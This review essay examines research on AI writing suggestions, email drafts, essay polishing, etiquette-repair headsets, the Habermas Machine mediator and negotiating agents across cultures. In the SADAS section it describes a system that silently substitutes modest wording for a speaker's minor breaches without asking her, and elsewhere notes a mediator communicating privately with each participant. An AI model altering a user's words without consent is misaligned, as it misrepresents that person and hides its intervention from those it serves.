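One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps, worshipping cows, and setting off firecrackers. Another, writing with AI suggestions, liked Diwali "because of the lights and sweets" and called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". This writer also mentioned wearing new clothes and exchanging gifts, and with a few changes, much of the description could be about Christmas.

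The texts about biryani differ in a similar way. The writer without AI makes it in the style of Malabar, a region of southern India, and serves it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The writer with AI praises its "rich flavors and spices" and the way it melts in the mouth. Agarwal and colleagues call this exoticization, meaning that it describes Indian food from a Western point of view.

These examples compare texts by different people, and other texts fit the pattern less well. The person who wrote about biryani without AI also calls nutmeg "exotic". The researchers say the Diwali texts written with AI left out details such as firecrackers, but the one they print mentions fireworks and oil lamps. Another text written with AI, about the south Indian new year, describes offering a special dish to the gods before the family eats it. Without a count of such details, it is hard to know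 how much was lost.

There is even less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with AI wrote about sushi and none without it did, but Christmas was about equally common in both groups (14% and 13%). Agarwal and colleagues report that 54% of unaided Indians chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 out of 36 (44%) of those with AI. The 16 appears to be a counting error. Their list of everyone's choices contains 16 different Indian names, but several people chose Shah Rukh Khan or the former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam. Counting people instead of names gives 23 out of 36 (64%). So the Indians with AI were slightly more likely to choose an Indian, even though almost all the names they first saw were Western.

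So the suggestions probably affected how people described things more than what they chose to describe. This may be because a writer who loves Shah Rukh Khan will notice and reject the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone", but has less reason to reject "rich flavors".

### Adopting a phrase and learning it

The suggestions were not translations. Participants also never wrote without the tool after using it, so the experiment can't show that the Indian participants learned to write differently. Accepting a suggestion may not affect how a person writes later. In the picture-guessing game run by Yakura and colleagues, people did keep using a chatbot's words after the chatbot was gone, but this was only minutes later.

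The experiment shows that people will submit a machine's phrasing as their own when they are free to refuse it. This matters even if they learn nothing, because a writing assistant also changes what Indians send to other Indians, while a translator changes only messages between cultures. If enough people use the same assistant, readers will see its style in messages from their own colleagues.

Writing in English may have increased the effect. Most of the Indian writers were presumably not native speakers, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-native speakers found suggestions more useful than native speakers did. Some of the Indian writers may have wanted help with their English and got American phrasing with it.

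In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 people the same model and much the same tasks as the earlier study. Indians again took more of their text from the AI than Americans did (44% against 18%). The two groups modified suggestions at similar rates. Everyone in this study had AI, so it did not retest whether AI makes the two groups' writing more alike.

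The experiment also tested whether a warning would help, by showing some participants a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values, such as how important religion is, before they wrote. In the group that saw the chart before doing anything else, the AI's share of the text was 24%, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and the texts were less alike. But in two other groups, who answered the same questions themselves before seeing the chart, the texts were more alike than those of people who saw no chart. A warning may therefore make people rely less on AI without reliably making their writing more varied.

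### A model made in India

A more obvious remedy is a model adapted to local culture. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) had Indians write the same kinds of text with suggestions from Sarvam-M, a general-purpose model that an Indian company had trained further on Indian languages. The average similarity of these texts to unaided Indian writing was 0.575, compared with 0.559 for texts written with GPT-4o, a statistically significant but small difference. The unaided and GPT-4o groups are exactly as large as in the earlier experiment, so the researchers may have reused its data. If so, this is not an independent replication.

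Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as a festival, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. Telling the model that it was helping an Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still produced phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The texts hardly became more similar to those written without AI (0.578).

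The further training may even have made the model worse. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether one may pass the salt with the left hand, Sarvam-M was right 35% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The model it was built from was right 61% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortage of text written by Indians about Indian life, since developers of such models often train them on instructions translated from English. They tested fairly small models, and a much larger one trained on Indian writing from the start might do better.

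### Japanese and American emails

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote in their own languages, which avoided the problem of second-language English. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two they could use an AI draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic, in random order. The Japanese and English versions of each draft were translations of each other.

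A bilingual coder counted indirect and softening expressions, such as "would it be possible to", per 100 words. In the unaided emails, the Japanese writers used significantly more of them than the Americans. The table shows how the counts changed with each draft.

| | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Subtracting one row from the other gives the change in the difference between the two countries. The Japanese lead in softening expressions fell by about 3.2 per 100 words when both groups used the direct draft, and by about 4.7 when both used the indirect draft. It would have grown by 0.8 if each group had received only the draft that suited it. Giving everyone the same style therefore reduces the difference, even if that style isn't American.

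Sakai and colleagues emphasize that drafts had a larger effect when they clashed with the writer's culture. This follows almost automatically from participants keeping most of every draft, which supplied roughly 90% of the final text. A Japanese employee who already writes much like the indirect draft can keep nearly all of it and still write much as usual. The Japanese participants did resist the direct draft slightly, since 87% of their text came from it, compared with 90% from the indirect one.

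Everyday AI drafts would probably have a weaker effect, because the researchers chose the most contrasting pairs they could find. When not assigned a style, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 10.5 softening expressions per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English, so a draft requested in Japanese will usually be more indirect than one requested in English. The analysis also leaves out the 3% of Japanese participants and 36% of Americans who did not open both drafts. Some of these Americans said they wanted to sound genuine or did not trust AI with delicate matters.

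The unaided emails show that Japanese and American workers still wrote differently in 2026, but data from one point in time can't show whether the difference is shrinking. The experiment also didn't test whether the drafts had a lasting effect on how people wrote. A fourth email, written without a draft, would have shown at least whether they kept the new style a few minutes later.

### Polishing second-language essays

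Many people ask AI to improve a draft they have already written, which lets the AI change every sentence. *The Cost of Perfect English* examines this with 106 English essays by students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The models cut the frequency of words such as "you" and "we" by 73% to 89%. Gemini 1.5 halved the frequency of hedges, GPT-4o barely changed it, and DeepSeek raised it slightly.

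The loss of personal voice is easier to see. One student asked whether restaurants should ban smoking and wrote, "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." GPT-4o replaced the question with a statement that the issue "has sparked considerable debate" and called second-hand smoke a "universally acknowledged" hazard. This kept the student's argument but removed the anger. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise finds that using AI makes arguments more neutral.

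It is less clear whether this is a cultural change. The models were prompted to meet "the standards of elite American/British academic discourse", which partly explains the changes, and the study didn't compare the results with those from a plainer prompt. Many teachers in any country would also tell a student to cut "I hate them". The study interprets the smaller variation among the polished essays as a loss of regional diversity, but it doesn't compare the three regions. Some of that variation had to shrink once "you" and "we" had almost disappeared, because essays that hardly use a word can't differ much in how often they use it.

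The study also cites Moon (2025), in which ChatGPT made students' email requests to professors more direct. That would be a clearer change in politeness than a change to an essay about smoking, because a request imposes on a particular person.

How much of a writer's style survives AI editing depends on what the writer asks for. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), language models could often still identify the native language of people writing in English after AI had corrected only the grammar, because word choice and ways of framing ideas remained. Edits for fluency and paraphrasing removed more of these traces. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, finds that asking the AI to keep the author's voice makes its changes smaller but mostly leaves their direction the same. The request does more to stop a model from adding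 flourishes than to stop it from removing contractions and the word "I".

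## AI assistants that flag breaches of etiquette or draft common ground

Writing assistants suggest different words without explaining why. Other AI systems intervene more openly. Some warn a speaker that a remark breaks the listener's norms, and others draft a statement that people who disagree might all accept.

### The DARPA programme

The US Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA (2021), announced a programme to help people in conversation "when miscommunications seem imminent". *Computational Cultural Understanding* explains that miscommunication can derail negotiations and contribute to war, and that existing software offered negotiators little beyond basic translation. DARPA wanted software that, like the human interpreters who work with US forces, would recommend how to act within another society's norms.

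*Phase 1 Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program* (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes how to test such assistants. Someone talks to a native speaker of another language whose culture they know little about, with help from a human cultural interpreter, from the assistant with or without machine translation, or from machine translation alone. Both speakers then fill in a questionnaire about how the conversation went. The assistant should do better than machine translation alone and come close to the human interpreter.

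People can be satisfied with a conversation they have misunderstood, as Songyun was after Li Zibiao made up an admission and attributed it to Macartney. In a separate test, the software had to find norms in recorded conversations and mark each as followed or broken, but the test plan did not yet score whether those marks were right.

### A compliment in Mandarin

Hua, Li and colleagues (2024) built *SADAS*, an assistant for two people who don't know each other's language or culture. One wears a headset that displays text. DARPA funded *RENOVI* (2024), similar research on repairing breaches of norms.

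Suppose Megan wears the headset on a visit to a Chinese company, where a senior manager, Zhao, tells her in Mandarin that her presentation was excellent. Megan answers, "Thanks! I worked really hard on it." This exchange is invented, but the norm it breaks comes from *NormDial* (2023), a collection of artificial Chinese and English conversations. A Chinese person praised by someone of higher status can reply, "I still have many shortcomings", and promise to learn from their seniors.

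With this norm on its list, an assistant like SADAS would translate Megan's reply and then work through five steps:

1. Identify the kind of norm involved, here how to answer a compliment.
2. Judge whether the reply breaks it.
3. Rate the breach as serious if it could upset Zhao, damage the relationship or end a negotiation, and otherwise as minor.
4. Write a replacement, such as "Thank you, but I still have many shortcomings and hope to learn from you."
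5. Explain that Chinese employees often answer a senior person's praise modestly.

If the breach is serious, the system shows Megan her own words, the replacement and the explanation, and she chooses which version Zhao will hear. If it is minor, the system speaks the replacement without asking her. Mentioning her hard work would probably count as minor, so Zhao would hear Megan admit to shortcomings she never mentioned. The added apology to Ogawa raised the same problem, but here a severity rating determines whether the system asks the speaker first.

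Hua and colleagues tested the system in 40 conversations of about 30 turns each. It found 25 minor breaches and 117 serious ones. The headset wearers accepted the repair for 56 of the serious ones (48%). They were told to accept a repair only if it suited the culture better and kept their meaning, so the acceptance rate reflects the quality of the repairs more than what people would freely choose. If the repairs for minor breaches were no better, about half of those 25 remarks should have been left alone. The intended users would also find the repairs harder to judge, because someone who doesn't know Chinese etiquette can rely only on the system's explanation.

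### Missed breaches and false alarms

In a test on written Chinese conversations, SADAS found about 68% of the breaches of etiquette, and about 81% of the remarks it flagged were real breaches. The 81% figure would probably be lower in ordinary conversation. For *MINDS* (2025), Sahu, Som and colleagues recorded 31 conversations in which one person spoke English and the other Mandarin or Spanish. Breaches were infrequent, and most likely when people criticized or disagreed with each other.

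Suppose a detector catches 68% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable remarks (the 5% is invented). If half of all remarks are breaches, 93% of its warnings are correct, but only 42% are correct if one remark in 20 is a breach.

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues tested it in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know* (2025). They wrote eight two-line conversations, four with a breach and four without. The breaches came from differences in power distance (how far people accept unequal power) or uncertainty avoidance (how much they prefer rules and stability). They made 64 versions of each by varying the speakers' age, gender and nationality. GPT-4o had to answer in one word whether a "cross-cultural violation" had occurred.

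| Breach | Difference | Versions flagged, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a plan to enter a competition because the rules are unclear | Uncertainty avoidance | 4 |
| Telling a nervous colleague not to be so worried | Uncertainty avoidance | 2 |
| Refusing to question a possible mistake by human resources | Power distance | 38 |
| Turning down a request for help because employees should have their own ideas | Power distance | 48 |

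GPT-4o caught 92 of the 256 breaches (36%) and wrongly flagged one of the 256 acceptable conversations. In a small trial, the earlier model GPT-3.5 had flagged too many conversations, catching 93% of the breaches but recognizing only 57% of the acceptable conversations as acceptable.

Some of GPT-4o's misses may be reasonable. Telling a nervous colleague not to worry could be tactless or kind in any country, and the researchers did not ask people from the four countries whether they would have minded. The 512 versions also come from only eight conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on which conversations the researchers wrote.

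The differences between versions of the same conversation are harder to defend. GPT-4o flagged 47% of the breaches between two men but only 31% to 34% of those involving a woman, although gender should have made no difference. It never flagged a breach between an Indian and a Mexican, which Weng and colleagues consider a possible sign of bias. But that pair appeared only in the 32 versions about uncertainty avoidance, and at its usual rate for those, GPT-4o would have flagged only one or two.

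An AI assistant can correctly flag a sentence but give a doubtful explanation of what is wrong with it. Vieira, Amaro and Nixon (2026), in *Assessing LLMs for Culturally Sensitive Communication in European Portuguese*, gave three models and seven people 60 sentences, half of which contained a problem such as an insult, a stereotype or a cultural misunderstanding. The models spotted problems better than the non-experts did, but both models and people agreed poorly on what kind of problem each sentence had.

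### Whose norm counts as broken

An assistant with a fixed list of norms can stereotype people by ignoring differences within a culture. Zhao might have studied in Boston and find Megan's sudden modesty strange, but the list only covers Chinese people in general. Weng and colleagues likewise had to assign attitudes to power and uncertainty by nationality, and they note that Geert Hofstede, who devised these dimensions, discourages applying them to individuals.

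How norms get onto the list also matters. ChatGPT generated the norms in NormDial, and people then checked them. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) reports that the norms GPT-4 finds in stories from different cultures are often not wrong, but are less specific to the culture than they should be. GPT-4 also avoided stating stereotypes openly, but the researchers could easily draw them out. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that "norm" can mean either what a group expects or how its members behave on average. A list that mixes the two could present a common habit as an obligation.

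Hua and colleagues trained their system on Chinese conversations but wrote that the norms in them apply across cultures. Yet in their ethics statement, they cautioned against treating the system's norms as universal. The caution is better advice, because an assistant that applied one country's norms everywhere would push other cultures toward them.

Someone also has to decide whose norms the assistant applies. Megan's "Thanks!" is good manners in the United States, so the assistant could just as well have told Zhao that Americans often accept praise directly. In the SADAS test, all the conversations concerned Chinese norms and only the English speaker wore a headset, so only the English speaker had to adapt. That is reasonable for a visitor to China, but less clearly so on a video call, where neither person is the host.

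A more modest assistant would describe the norm and let Megan decide. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a system that generates descriptions of norms, instructs its model to describe them "without judging the person or deciding what they should do". Hospital interpreters do something similar when they explain a custom openly.

An explanation can also teach Megan a Chinese norm, which she may start to follow with Chinese colleagues. She learns nothing when an assistant silently adapts her message to what Zhao will expect according to the list. If the list exaggerates how modest Chinese employees are, she will learn that exaggeration from the explanation.

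### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for political disagreements. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

In a typical session, five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the top-ranked drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, which the participants also rank.

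The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In one, with 439 people in 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view.

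People's own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions, but it did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI.

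The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, in line with the minority's average share of a divided group (29%). In the statements revised after participants' criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. But participants' views still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, so a minority could gain influence over the text while losing supporters.

In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. These shifts could come from the arguments or from a bias in the AI that drafted the group statements. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction people moved, which is some evidence against bias but doesn't rule it out.

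All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and discussed British issues, so these experiments do not test mediation between cultures. Tessler and colleagues saw no reason why the results would hold only there. However, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in another language or in non-standard English. In a mixed group, the model might then choose a statement that some members do not like because it predicted their preferences wrongly. It could also count politeness as agreement if some participants call a statement "a little difficult" when they mean no.

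Aiming for agreement is also a choice of values. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated such doubts in 2024, arguing that a group statement can record disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

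### AI agents that negotiate

AI can also negotiate in people's place. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), two AI agents each represent a culture and adjust their proposals to find guidelines both can accept. Any agreement they reach is based only on a model's idea of what each culture wants, and models' stated values tend to be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's.

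*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) reports 432 negotiations between two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash over second-hand goods and housing. The table shows how often they reached a deal.

| Instructions to the buyer | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Be cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Be headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All negotiations | 52.5% | 77.3% |

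Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but in Korean sellers conceded more and softened their refusals more often. With another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, the overall difference was smaller (14 percentage points instead of 25) and less certain. The instructions were in the same language as the negotiation, so if the Korean word for "headstrong" sounds milder than the English one, that could explain part of the effect.

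The buyer and seller always used the same language, and the goods and prices stayed American, so this isn't a test of negotiation between Koreans and Americans either. But it suggests that if a Korean and an American each had an agent negotiate for them, the language the agents used could affect whether they reached a deal. Both people could read the terms, but neither would know what the agents would have agreed to in the other language.

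### What people can inspect, reject and correct

Even when SADAS intervenes openly, only the person wearing the headset knows. Zhao hears a modest reply and can't tell whether the modesty is Megan's. The Habermas Machine shows its statement to everyone, and participants know that an algorithm wrote it. But it communicates with each person privately, much as Li went back and forth between Macartney and the Qing officials, so nobody can check whether it has represented the others fairly.

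There is good evidence that people's corrections improve the result. In an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, 245 participants ranked revised statements from a version of the machine that had received their criticisms above statements from a version that had not. However, the procedure required everyone to write a criticism, just as SADAS required its users to choose. People who are free to leave AI text alone often do, as when the Japanese and American employees kept roughly 90% of their email drafts.

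Checking also takes time. SADAS needed an average of 6.7 seconds to translate and repair a remark with a minor breach, compared with 1.5 seconds when there was nothing to repair, not counting any time spent reading an explanation. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people in AI-mediated deliberation still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but people would see less of how their views changed.

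Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences so they can correct the wrong ones. The machine could also ask for clarification when a prediction is uncertain. Someone who called a draft "a little difficult" could then explain that they meant "no" before the machine counted them as a supporter.
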